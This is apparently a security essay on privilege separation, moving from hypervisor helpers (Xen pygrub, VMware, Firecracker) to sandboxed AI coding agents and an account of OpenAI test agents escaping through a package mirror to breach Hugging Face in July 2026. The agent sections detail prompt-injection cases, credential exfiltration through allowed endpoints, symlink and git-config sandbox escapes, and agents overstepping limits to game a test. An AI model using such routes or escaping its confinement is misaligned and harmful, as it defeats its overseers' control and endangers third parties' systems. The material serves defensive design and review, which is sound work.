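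In 2023, after at least one report of such a bug, Xen Project examined the file-system library and lost confidence that it was fit to read guests' disks with root's rights. The developers fixed the reported bug, but they also added a mode in which pygrub has few rights to lose. The patch by Vallejo (2023) confines it as follows:

1. Pygrub gets its own root directory, which holds the guest's disk and little else.
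2. It can't change that directory, and can write only to its output files.
3. A limit of 128 MiB on file size stops it from filling dom0's disk.
4. It drops root's user and group identities.
5. On Linux it also gets its own view of mounted file systems, its own network and its own channels for communicating with other processes.

The disk is in the directory only because the library opens it by path and can't accept an open file descriptor. Passing a descriptor would have been neater, for the reasons Hardy's compiler illustrates, but would have required changing the library.

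In July 2026 the project disclosed five more flaws in the library, all in its code for the file system used on CDs, which read lengths or positions from the disk without checking them. With pygrub running as root, a guest could use these flaws to take over the host. In the confined mode, according to CERT-Renater's copy of the advisory, the guest can only escalate to pygrub's limited context. The developers designed the confinement in 2023 without knowing about these flaws, so this case is better evidence for privilege separation than OpenSSH's list of old bugs that its split would have contained.

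Xen Project's *pygrub is only supported in de-privileged mode* (2026) ended support for running pygrub with full rights, because people had reported further flaws in the library and the project expected more. Even without those rights, a captured pygrub can attack dom0's Linux kernel, and the dom0 code that loads the extracted guest kernel has to treat that kernel as hostile. But a captured pygrub can do little new harm by returning a bad kernel, because the guest could always choose its own.

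### Attacks that skip the helper

Confining a helper doesn't protect a hypervisor from guests that attack it directly. XSA-500, from the same batch of July advisories, concerns a call that any guest can use to copy data to or from memory that another guest has shared with it. Xen could check permission for one page of memory and then copy a different one. An ordinary guest might use this to take over the host without involving QEMU, so stub domains don't prevent the attack. The Xen project knew of no workaround.

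Removing code from the hypervisor helps protect against both guests and captured helpers. Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-07-28* (2026) lists nine advisories from that day that don't affect its security. Six of them, including the vNUMA flaw and both pygrub advisories, are listed because Qubes OS doesn't use the affected feature or has disabled it. The other three are listed because Qubes OS uses an older version of Xen, because the flaw only causes denial of service, or because a qube can leak information only to itself. A cloud provider could not dismiss denial of service so easily, since one customer could use it to stop everyone else's machines.

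### VMware's flaws of 2025

Xen's advisories describe what an attacker could do, but in March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, disclosed three flaws that attackers had apparently already used. Each VMware virtual machine has a host process, called VMX, that handles many of a device model's tasks. On VMware's ESXi hypervisor, it runs in a sandbox.

| Flaw | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22226 | An administrator inside a guest can read memory from the VMX process |
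| CVE-2025-22224 | An administrator inside a guest can run code in the VMX process |
| CVE-2025-22225 | Someone who controls the VMX process can write to the hypervisor's kernel and escape the sandbox |

An attacker can chain the three flaws, using the leak to find where things are in VMX's memory, the next flaw to take over VMX, and the last to escape its sandbox. CVE-2025-22224 is another flaw in which data can change after it is checked.

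VMware's privilege separation worked as intended, since attackers who captured VMX still needed a second flaw to control the host. But they had one, so that requirement shouldn't reassure an organization that expects well-resourced attackers, especially if a single host runs most of its servers. Against such attackers, the useful measure of isolation is how much of the kernel or hypervisor the captured helper can still attack.

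### Jailed device models

Two newer programs reduce that exposure by combining a virtual machine with a process sandbox. Amazon developed Firecracker to run its customers' short-lived programs, and some services now use it for code written by AI agents. Google developed crosvm for ChromeOS. Both use KVM, the part of Linux that turns the kernel into a hypervisor, so their device models are ordinary processes on the host's kernel. An attacker who captures a device model can then attack that kernel, just like an attacker who captures an OpenSSH child process.

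Firecracker emulates only a handful of simple devices, which leaves a guest much less code to attack than QEMU would. Before the virtual machine starts, a companion program called the jailer confines the Firecracker process to its own directory, separates it from the host's other processes and network, limits its resources and drops its root privileges. Firecracker then applies a filter that permits only the system calls it needs.

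Crosvm goes further and can divide the device model itself, running each emulated device in a separate process with its own list of permitted system calls. The disk process may use the disk's file but doesn't need to open network connections, so an attacker who captures it doesn't automatically gain the network device's rights. This division protects the host better than the guest, because the processes generally share access to the guest's memory, and a captured disk process can still corrupt the guest's operating system.

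An attacker in a stub domain faces Xen, which is much smaller than Linux but has calls that only a device model can make. An attacker in Firecracker's jail faces whatever parts of Linux and KVM the permitted system calls can reach. No study has compared the two directly. In either case, as in Lefeuvre and colleagues' study, the number of permitted calls is a poor guide to the risk, since ioport_mapping alone was enough to crash a Xen host.

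## Sandboxed AI agents: finding the helpers and what they can do

A sandbox, such as a virtual machine or a jail, can confine the commands an AI agent runs, but much of the agent usually works outside it. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a project's files, runs tests and looks things up on the web, normally with the rights of the developer who started it. Several components share this work, each with its own rights, so a reviewer who examines only the sandbox will miss much of what a compromised agent can reach.

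### The parts of an agent

| Component | Job | What it may add to a captured agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model and runtime | The model chooses each action, and the runtime, an ordinary program, carries it out | Whatever the runtime may do, which is often everything the user may do |
| Command sandbox | Runs the shell commands that the model writes | The files and network addresses that the sandbox leaves open |
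| Tool servers | Offer further actions, such as querying a database or issuing a refund | Every right the server holds |
| Network proxy | Passes traffic from the sandbox to permitted destinations | Everything those destinations let a visitor do |
| Credential holder | Keeps passwords and keys, and uses or lends them for the agent | Whatever those credentials open |
| The user's editor and version control | Work on the same files, outside the sandbox | Whatever these programs do because of what the files contain |

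Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Some run on the user's machine, while others belong to outside companies, which can change what a tool does after the user has approved it.

The agent is the helper here, and the design has to protect the user's account. The runtime complicates this division because it takes instructions from the model, which an attacker may control, yet often holds all of the user's rights. OpenSSH's monitor is in a similar position, but it accepts only a few kinds of request, while a coding agent's runtime may accept any shell command.

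### Why a reviewer should assume capture

A language model receives the user's request, the files it opens and the web pages it visits as one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them instead of the user's. The attacker doesn't need a memory error and may never connect to the user's machine.

Filtering out every instruction would not work, because some are legitimate. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of a request to delete a file, which may be part of a cleanup the user wanted or part of an attack, depending on who wrote it and what task the user set. They therefore define this kind of injection by its context, as a case where the agent follows an instruction from a source with no authority and the resulting action doesn't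 serve the user's task. To apply this definition exactly, a defense would have to identify which text caused each action, and nobody can yet extract that information reliably from a neural network.

Training makes injection less likely to succeed. In one benchmark, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attacks on the Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Other models did much worse in a test reported in Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), in which the attacker presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60 percent of trials on average, and 15 leading models did so in 19 percent.

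Sometimes the malicious text comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The model followed those instructions in 24 of 25 runs. Agents also exceed their limits without an attacker, and Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

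An attacker who injects a prompt controls the agent's requests but leaves the runtime's code intact, which is less control than they would get by exploiting a memory error in an OpenSSH child process. That difference can disappear if a request changes the runtime. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. With permission checks switched off, all three could edit their own settings files, though the test didn't establish whether the changes took effect. It is safer for a review to assume that the attacker controls both the model and the runtime.

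### Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex

Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine. Anthropic's documentation describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that covers only the shell commands the model runs and the processes they start. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default write to the project's directory and a temporary one, and can read almost the whole computer. Network traffic goes through a socket to a proxy outside the sandbox. Anthropic says the proxy checks the destination and prompts the user about new ones.

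The sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, a behavior that OpenSSH's developers abandoned in release 10.4. A setting makes Claude Code exit instead.

| What runs outside Claude Code's sandbox | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Built-in tools for files and the web | Claude Code's own permission rules |
| Local tool servers, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments | The user's own rights |
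| Commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox | Permission rules, then the user's own rights |
| Commands that the model retries after the sandbox blocks them | Approval by the user, a standing rule or another model, depending on the mode |

Several routes around the sandbox are easy to miss. A rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file doesn't stop the built-in reading tool from doing so. A standing rule that allows a command also lets the model retry it outside the sandbox without asking the user. Anthropic also warns against excluding from the sandbox any program that runs instructions from a project file, because the model can write the file and then run the program with the user's full rights. To put the built-in tools, tool servers and hooks behind one boundary, users have to run all of Claude Code in a container, virtual machine or similar enclosure, as Anthropic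 advises.

Many users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so the agent runs commands in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The virtual machine can access nothing on the host except a settings folder and a folder that the user selects. The user's passwords stay in the host's credential store, and the virtual machine gets only a limited token for the session.

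At first, Cowork's runtime also ran inside the virtual machine, so no process outside it had the authority to grant the agent an exception. But the whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the runtime to the host. It also moved the local tool servers there. Anthropic considers the effect of moving the runtime minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. The agent's commands do remain confined, but the runtime handles text from strangers, and a flaw in it could now expose the host. A reviewer's diagram also needs to show each local tool server as a separate component.

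According to Li and colleagues, Codex CLI by default uses a kernel sandbox to prevent writes outside the project, whereas Claude Code asks the user for permission. The kernel sandbox is more dependable. Anthropic found that its users approved about 93 percent of permission requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew.

Gemini CLI illustrates a different weakness, that a check in one tool doesn't limit the agent if another tool can do the same thing. Its file tool blocked writes outside the project even with permission checks switched off, but its shell tool had no such restriction. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used the shell to write a file outside the project, four times after the file tool had blocked the write.

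### Tool servers with more rights than the task needs

A captured agent can use a tool server's rights, including any that the task doesn't require. Suppose a server lets an agent look up orders but connects to the database with an account that can also delete them. If the server accepts free-form queries, a captured agent can delete orders too.

Local services can have the same effect even if nobody set them up for the agent. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) lists a disclosed escape from the sandboxes of Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and the Cursor editor through the socket of Docker, a service that starts containers. Docker normally runs as root, so a command that can send it requests can have it start a container with access to the rest of the machine. The sandboxes left this powerful deputy accessible, as su was in CrackArmor.

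*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. After compromising one developer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to compromise two more engineers. They obtained a token for deploying software and eventually reached the service that signs transactions.

Vendors can't always patch this kind of problem, because the server may be doing what its owner configured it to do. The owner has to give each server a separate account with only the rights its task needs. Anthropic notes that an organization can deploy an agent with read-only database access much more widely than one that can also write to the database.

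### Allowed destinations that carry data out

A proxy usually checks where traffic is going, but not what it will do there. Claude Cowork's proxy had to allow traffic to Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use its models. Outside researchers reported a case in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent read other files in the folder and used that key to upload them to Anthropic's file service, which put them in the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on its list of allowed addresses.

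Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. The proxy can't run on Anthropic's servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as any other customer's. But because it runs inside the virtual machine, an attacker who gained full control of the guest system might be able to interfere with it.

Anthropic now treats allowing an agent to reach an address as allowing it to use every function available there. A reviewer should do the same and list what each permitted service can do, including accepting uploads and fetching data from elsewhere. The list should include even a mirror that only supplies software packages, as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face showed.

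### Files that a program outside the sandbox runs

A sandbox confines a program while it runs, but the files it writes remain afterwards, and programs outside the sandbox may act on them. Claude Code was once such a program. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it, and the project's settings file defined a hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads and runs such settings only after the user accepts.

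An outsider supplied the file in that case, but a captured agent can write one too. Commey cites seven sandbox escapes that the company Pillar Security published in July 2026. Most worked by planting a file in the project for another tool to execute, which left the sandbox itself intact. In a related case, a sandboxed agent replaced the copy of the Python interpreter in a project's folder, and the Cursor editor then ran the replacement outside the sandbox.

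The project folder corresponds to the cache in the worked example of the parser, the cache and the updater. The diagram needs an arrow from the folder to every program that executes something in it. Build scripts and tests are the hardest to handle, because the developer wants the agent to edit them and then runs them. No rule about file names can separate a good edit from a bad one, so someone has to review the change.

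### Names that lead to a different object

In 2026 Wiz disclosed that six coding assistants would write to a project file that was a symbolic link, a file that only points to another one. The link led to a file in the user's home directory. The approval dialog showed the link's name, so the user approved a change to the project file, but the assistant changed the file in the home directory.

Commands have the same weakness. A list of permitted commands may include one that normally only reads but has an option that writes to a file. Researchers used such an option in git, the version control program, to overwrite a project's git settings in Codex CLI. The next routine git command ran a program specified in the new settings.

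GitHub published a security advisory for a related flaw in its Copilot CLI. Git treats any folder with the right contents as a repository, whatever its name, and a repository's settings can make git run a program. So an attacker could hide a repository inside an innocent-looking project, and the program would run when the agent used git there.

Hardy's remedy is to use a handle instead of a name. This is harder to apply to a language model because a model can only produce text. Another component has to turn the name into an object before anyone decides whether to allow the request.

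### Commey's broker

Commey built a broker for macOS that works this way. The whole agent, including its runtime, runs in a kernel sandbox called a cell. It can't read the contents of project files, contact the network or start programs. It can only send signed requests to the broker through one socket, and the broker handles each request in six steps:

1. It verifies the signature and rejects copies of earlier requests.
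2. It works out which object the request refers to, for example by following links to the actual file.
3. It applies the operator's policy to that object, and allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person.
4. If it holds the request, it shows the reviewer the real operation. For example, if config.txt is a link to .env, a file that often contains passwords, the reviewer sees a request to read .env.
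5. It checks that it has reached the object it authorized, then carries out the request.
6. It records the outcome in a signed log.

When the broker starts a program such as git or Python, it confines the program to a second sandbox, which it generates from the same policy. The program can't start other programs. A person's approval covers one use of one object and expires after ten minutes.

Commey wrote 74 scripted attacks and judged each by its actual effect, such as whether a marked secret reached a server. All 74 succeeded against an agent with no defenses. The table shows how many succeeded against an allowlist of tools, against the same allowlist with a sandbox around commands, and against the broker.

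| Kind of attack | Attacks | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker | Held for review by the broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files that outside tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse of approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
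| Actions that bypass the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The command sandbox stopped none of the eight attacks that planted a file for another tool, because the harm happened after the sandboxed command had finished. The two attacks that defeated the broker both sent a secret key to a permitted address; one encoded the key and the other split it in two. The broker scans outgoing data for text that looks like a key, but an attacker can always disguise the key. Like Cowork's upload flaw, this is a problem with what a permitted destination accepts.

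The cell matters as much as the broker. When Commey removed the cell, 12 attacks succeeded instead of two, because the agent could read files directly and approve its own requests. Commey also recreated the mechanisms of ten publicly disclosed incidents, including the ones involving links, git settings and the Docker socket. All ten got past the allowlist, and six got past the command sandbox. The broker blocked seven and held three for review.

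The gap between 56 and 2 somewhat overstates the broker's advantage. Eleven of the attacks target signed requests and approvals, which the simpler designs in the test don't have, so those designs automatically fail against all eleven. Without those attacks, the allowlist with a command sandbox fails against 45 of 63, and the broker still fails against two. Real products also ask users for permission, which the simpler designs never did.

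The 14 attacks held for review are stopped only if the reviewer rejects them. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded, a larger increase than from removing any other single defense. The broker shows the reviewer the true operation, which would have helped with the misleading link names. But nobody has tested whether reviewers would make the right decision, and Anthropic's 93 percent approval rate is a reason to doubt it.

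### What the broker costs, and its own flaws

The broker adds little delay. A request that does no work takes 4 milliseconds, and starting a program takes 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than without the broker. The lost functions are a bigger problem. The agent completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight requests for approval, and 4 of 7 full workflows. The simpler designs completed all of them. The failed workflows needed to create a Python environment, run a build that starts other programs, or use a common git shortcut for committing changes. Many software projects can't be built without starting other programs, so the present design wouldn't work for them.

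While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in the broker and fixed them all.

| Flaw | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Approval tied only to the wording of a request | A person approves reading a test certificate through a link, and a script then points the link at .env |
| Approval not tied to the state of the project | A person approves a commit, and the agent adds a malicious file to it |
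| Gap between check and use | A leftover process replaces a directory with a link after the check |
| Unprotected directory name | A script writes a file in an ordinary directory, then gives the directory a protected name |
| Rules that depended on capital letters | The agent writes to .VSCODE, and the editor reads the file as .vscode |
| Wrong git setting | Ordinary comparisons of files fail |
| File names copied into sandbox rules | A specially chosen name adds rules of its own and widens the sandbox |
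| Second name for a protected file | A program reads .env through the other name |

Seven of the eight flaws are confusions between a name and an object, the mistake Commey designed the broker to prevent. They occurred in checks that Commey treated as internal details. This suggests a careful team building a similar broker should expect such flaws, and that an audit has to cover approvals and generated rules as well as incoming requests.

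Commey wrote both the broker and the attacks, so the results cover only attacks that Commey thought of. Extending the set of attacks kept revealing new ways to disguise a name. The tests used one small Python project and scripted requests instead of a working agent. The list of files that outside tools might run covers only known tools. The broker also hasn't been ported to Linux, where a comparable sandboxing feature can't exclude particular files inside a permitted directory. The comparison is still useful for identifying what each layer misses, but 2 out of 74 is not an estimate of how often real attackers would succeed.

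### Permission to use a tool does not authorize every use

Even if the broker identifies the right object, it may be unable to determine whether the user wanted the action. For example, a payment tool can send money to the correct account when the user didn't want the payment made. Mellafe Zuvic separates two decisions that agent software often treats as one: whether the model may use a tool at all, and whether it may make this particular call, with these values, for this user.

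Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three limit which tools or actions an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a fixed rule before running it. In a test with a simulated shop, a model produced a call to change the account that receives the shop's money to an attacker's account. LangChain made the change because the model was allowed to use that tool and the account number had the right format.

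This makes the tool a confused deputy. The paper doesn't call this behavior a vulnerability in the three products, since their makers leave such checks to the developers who use the products. A reviewer therefore has to find out whether those developers added those checks.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each call with rules the operator wrote beforehand. It checks that the operator has listed the tool and any restricted values such as account numbers, that the amount is within a limit, and that the call carries a key to prevent repeats. It refuses any call that fails a check. The rules must come from somewhere the model can't influence, or the attacker could change them along with the request.

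ScopeGate blocked all 48 unauthorized calls in a fixed set. It also blocked all 29 that another model attempted over 40 rounds, even though that model received the reason each call was blocked. An early version accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount of money, because a simple comparison with the limit didn't reject it. The author built these tests too.

Such rules work well when the operator knows the permitted values in advance, as with a shop's own bank account, but less well for a tool that sends email to anyone the user names. A refund below the limit to a permitted account would also pass, even if a stranger's email had prompted it. To catch that, the check would need the context that Siu and colleagues describe, including whose instruction led to the call.

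### Removing a choice from the tool

Designers can avoid some of these decisions by giving the model fewer choices. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) studied software that serves many hotels from one database. Such software usually takes a hotel's number from the caller and checks that the caller's account may see that hotel. This check is enough for an ordinary program, whose code determines which number it sends. But a language model's choice depends on everything it has read, so an attacker who takes control of the model can reach every hotel the account covers.

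The researchers tested eight model configurations in 373 trials, but did not test every configuration under every design. The agent's account covered three hotels, but its task concerned only one. In the most informative trials, the request included a plausible reason to fetch another hotel's figures.

| Design of the tool | Trials | Other hotel's data disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplies a hotel number, and the server checks the account | 41 | 26 |
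| Model can't supply a hotel number | 56 | None through the tool, 12 by another route |
| Model supplies a hotel number, with an instruction never to fetch another hotel's data | 33 | None |

Under the usual design, models requested the other hotel's data in 26 trials, and the server supplied it every time because the account was entitled to it. Once the researchers removed the hotel number from the tool, no call could request the other hotel. But in 12 trials, agents with shell access changed the file that recorded which hotel they were working for. Removing the number therefore helps only if the agent can't switch hotels some other way. The production system takes the permitted hotels from a signed credential, which the agent can't alter.

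The written instruction also prevented every disclosure where the researchers tried it. Claude disclosed the data in all 18 trials without it and in none of the 18 with it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that removing the choice works better in practice. However, the two other large configurations that had disclosed data were never tested on this request with the instruction in place, and 33 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent.

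Removing the choice provides protection that doesn't depend on the model's behavior. A new model or a more persuasive attacker could defeat the instruction, but neither can use an option that the tool doesn't have. However, removing the choice can also block legitimate requests. An account holder may have a good reason to compare hotels, and the request in the experiment looked like such a case. If designers add a separate step for selecting a hotel, as Baig and colleagues allow, a captured model can use that step to reach any of the account's hotels.

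The layer that enforces the limit also matters. The production system that Baig and colleagues measured filters the data in application code, but its database account can read every hotel's records. Any code that gets a connection without going through the filter can therefore read them all. The researchers prefer to have the database enforce the limit, but had tried this only on a local copy.

Some products instead use a second model to judge each action. In tests by Hegelich and colleagues, a small model in this role blocked every attack but also refused 98.3 percent of harmless work. These results may not hold for larger models. Li and colleagues found that a much stronger model approved all 30 harmless actions in Codex CLI and 14 of the 15 that reached it in Claude Code. A more lasting problem is that the judge reads text the agent wrote, so an attacker who controls the agent can try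 to persuade the judge too.

### How far the comparison with operating systems goes

Many of these failures resemble known operating-system failures. Hegelich and colleagues argue that serious flaws in coding agents are often old ones, such as misleading links, leaked credentials and changes made after a check, and that agents make them easier to combine. Li and colleagues looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged only 11 to be essentially the same and 65 to be missing, including most of the protections.

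The comparison is most useful for deciding where to put a check. Li and colleagues apply an old standard for security monitors, which requires that every access pass through the monitor, that the programs it governs be unable to alter it, and that it be simple enough to verify. A rule in the model's prompt fails all three requirements. A kernel sandbox can meet them, but only for actions that go through it, which is why the tools outside Claude Code's sandbox matter so much.

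The count of 65 is less informative. Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms and judged most of the others from documents and their own analysis. A missing debugger isn't a security hole, and the real operating system beneath the agent still supplies many of the protections the agent lacks. The title's claim that agents run at "ring 0", the processor level reserved for the kernel, is also overstated. An agent normally has its user's rights, and the kernel still enforces their limits.

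A coding agent differs from an operating system when it relies on information that can be falsified through its own data. A kernel keeps its own record of which user started a process, whereas a coding agent relies on a transcript of the conversation, which it may be able to edit. When Li and colleagues put a forged entry in a saved session, all three products loaded it as a message from the user. An attacker would first need write access to the user's files, but a compromised agent may have that access. All three products also accepted a false time from a tool, though they ignored a false date in a note because they could check the system clock.

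An operating system also decides whether a program may open a file by comparing the program's identity with the file's permissions, regardless of the program's purpose. For an agent, the same refund or deletion may be right or wrong depending on whose words led to it. A kernel can't make that distinction, so some designers keep text from untrusted sources away from the model that chooses the actions.

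## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, which no outsider had captured, were trying to pass ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that requires a model to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing such work. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible; according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents were more likely to look for a way around the test when they had hard tasks and a long time to work on them.

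A reviewer can still treat these agents as captured helpers, because they used their rights for a purpose OpenAI didn't intend, much as an attacker would have. The breach therefore tests the three conditions privilege separation depends on: the helper has limited rights, whatever handles its requests can safely process hostile ones, and the kernel or hypervisor beneath both keeps them separate.

### Why a package mirror is a helper

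Each test ran in its own container, with a shell, Python and a tool for installing software packages. These packages usually come from public registries on the internet. OpenAI didn't want its containers to contact the registries directly, so it ran an internal mirror, a server that downloads packages from the registries and supplies them to the containers. The mirror ran Artifactory, a JFrog product. Some workloads could also get web content through a separate service that OpenAI calls WebCache.

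Besides storing files, the mirror took requests from containers inside the sandbox and used its internet access on their behalf. OpenAI had given the mirror this access but withheld direct access from the containers. That made the mirror a deputy, like the Docker service that some agent sandboxes left accessible.

By design, OpenAI also gave many workloads the same credential for the mirror, since they all needed to download packages. A shared credential makes it hard to tell agents' requests apart or to revoke a single agent's access. The mirror also connected containers that were otherwise separate. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, notes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity apart. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant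 to isolate from one another were in contact through the mirror, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### From May to July

The agents had been getting through the mirror for more than six weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The table follows OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet by making the mirror send requests for them |
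| June 26 | Agents use the shared credential and a flaw in the mirror to gain administrator rights over it |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to the test but let the test continue |
| July 4 and 5 | The mirror fails under the agents' activity, and responders discover the compromise |
| July 5 and 6 | OpenAI rebuilds the mirror and limits what agents can ask of it |
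| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt mirror |
| July 9 | Agents gain control of the virtual machine around their sandbox |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and begins to contain them |

In May the mirror was a confused deputy. It used its own network access to contact addresses that the agents had chosen, but the agents didn't yet control it. After June 26 they did, and within days they were running their own code on it. Better checks on the addresses in each request might have stopped the agents in May, but once they controlled the mirror, they could have switched those checks off. At that point, only a limit enforced from outside the mirror could have helped.

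The events of July 9 show most clearly how the design failed. Two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One then tried to contact the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, and root access to the machine didn't let the agent change those controls. The agent then reached the internet through the mirror, which the controls allowed it to contact. Breaking out of the container had helped it little, since agents had used the rebuilt mirror to reach the internet the day before.

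### Which walls fell and which held

| Boundary | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Block on direct internet access | Held on July 9, even against an agent that controlled the virtual machine |
| Container around the agent | Fell on July 9 |
| Virtual machine around that container | No reported escape to the hypervisor |
| The mirror's limits on where it sends requests | Fell by May 26, and again on July 8 |
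| The mirror's administrator rights | Fell on June 26, July 13 and July 19 |
| Separation between agents | Fell, because the agents shared the mirror |
| Container around the mirror | Fell on July 19 |

Each agent was directly permitted only to use a few tools and download packages, but through the mirror it could contact much of the internet, influence other agents, and affect workloads unrelated to its own task. Starting on July 9, agents replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's cache with one of their own. Any workload that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the replacement. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened, but the mirror's cache was as dangerous as the one in the worked example of the parser and the updater.

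The mirror also failed repeatedly under hostile requests, through different flaws. These failures decided the outcome because only the mirror had both a connection to the agents and a path to the internet.

OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents got from the container to the virtual machine on July 9, so the cause could have been a kernel flaw or a configuration error. On July 19, agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape the container that held the mirror and take over the machine it ran on. They then gained administrator rights over the surrounding cluster, a group of machines that run containers under common management. OpenAI says this later activity played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. It does show how much more damage agents that had captured the mirror could do once the kernel also failed.

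Agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. They had full control of the customer's container, but Modal says they did not compromise its platform or the isolation between customers.

### What the repair of July 5 and 6 missed

OpenAI took the compromised mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and built a new mirror. It blocked the paths that the agents had exploited, restricted the requests they could make, and removed the shared credential from new workloads. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror failed on July 6. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem when it resumed training. But less than 47 hours after the new mirror came online, agents got through it too, using another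 previously unknown flaw.

The repair addressed the flaws but kept the arrangement that made them dangerous. The sandboxes could still contact the new mirror, which could still contact the internet on request. Removing the shared credential also gave only limited protection because, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents obtained access tokens from the new mirror without logging in.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, and that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. OpenAI's dates cast doubt on the second claim. The agents found a new way through in about the time OpenAI had taken to close the old one, and by July 13 they were running code on the mirror again. Fast repairs are worth having, but if one more unknown flaw is enough to defeat the isolation,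 the isolation depends on nobody finding that flaw.

### JFrog's flaws and the configuration they needed

JFrog's security advisories list 13 Artifactory flaws published on July 27, of which JFrog rated eight high and five medium. Reports differ on how many OpenAI's models had found. Willison (2026) counted eight in the release notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, while Security Affairs reported nine in *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*.

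The severity ratings are a poor guide to what happened. Four of the five medium flaws allowed a caller to make the server send requests to addresses it wasn't supposed to contact. That may be a modest problem where every computer already has internet access, but in OpenAI's design, a flaw of this kind was enough to get past the network controls. JFrog also gave a medium rating to the flaw that let agents replace a trusted container image. A severity score describes a flaw in a typical installation, so a reviewer has to reassess it when the component helps isolate the system.

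Configuration probably also played some part. The software blog ToolsLib (2026) reports, citing JFrog's release notes, that the combined flaws become critical if an administrator has enabled anonymous access. This setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against enabling it in production. OpenAI doesn't state whether it had enabled anonymous access, but its report mentions parts of the mirror's storage that anyone could read without logging in.

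Turning anonymous access off would not have made the mirror safe, though. In August JFrog disclosed that some versions could give an unknown caller a token for the anonymous user even with anonymous access off. Later that month it disclosed a critical flaw that, in the default configuration, could give administrator rights to anyone able to contact the server. By September, open-source reporting indicated that attackers were using the second flaw, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

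JFrog published 43 flaws in Artifactory between July 27 and August 28, partly because more people were looking. But Artifactory also communicates with dozens of kinds of package registry, which requires a lot of request-handling code, and any of that code could contain another flaw. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* records that the company disabled remote plugin installation by default on September 5. The agents had used plugins to run their code on the mirror in June and July, so this change removes a method of attack rather than a single bug. On October 26, JFrog fixed several more high-severity flaws, whose details it has not yet released.

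### Hugging Face's dataset workers

The agents suspected that Hugging Face hosted material related to their test. They found working credentials for its users on the public internet, which allowed them to upload datasets. Hugging Face's worker processes open these untrusted files, and they also held credentials for its production systems. Before 2016, Android's mediaserver also processed untrusted files while holding broad rights.

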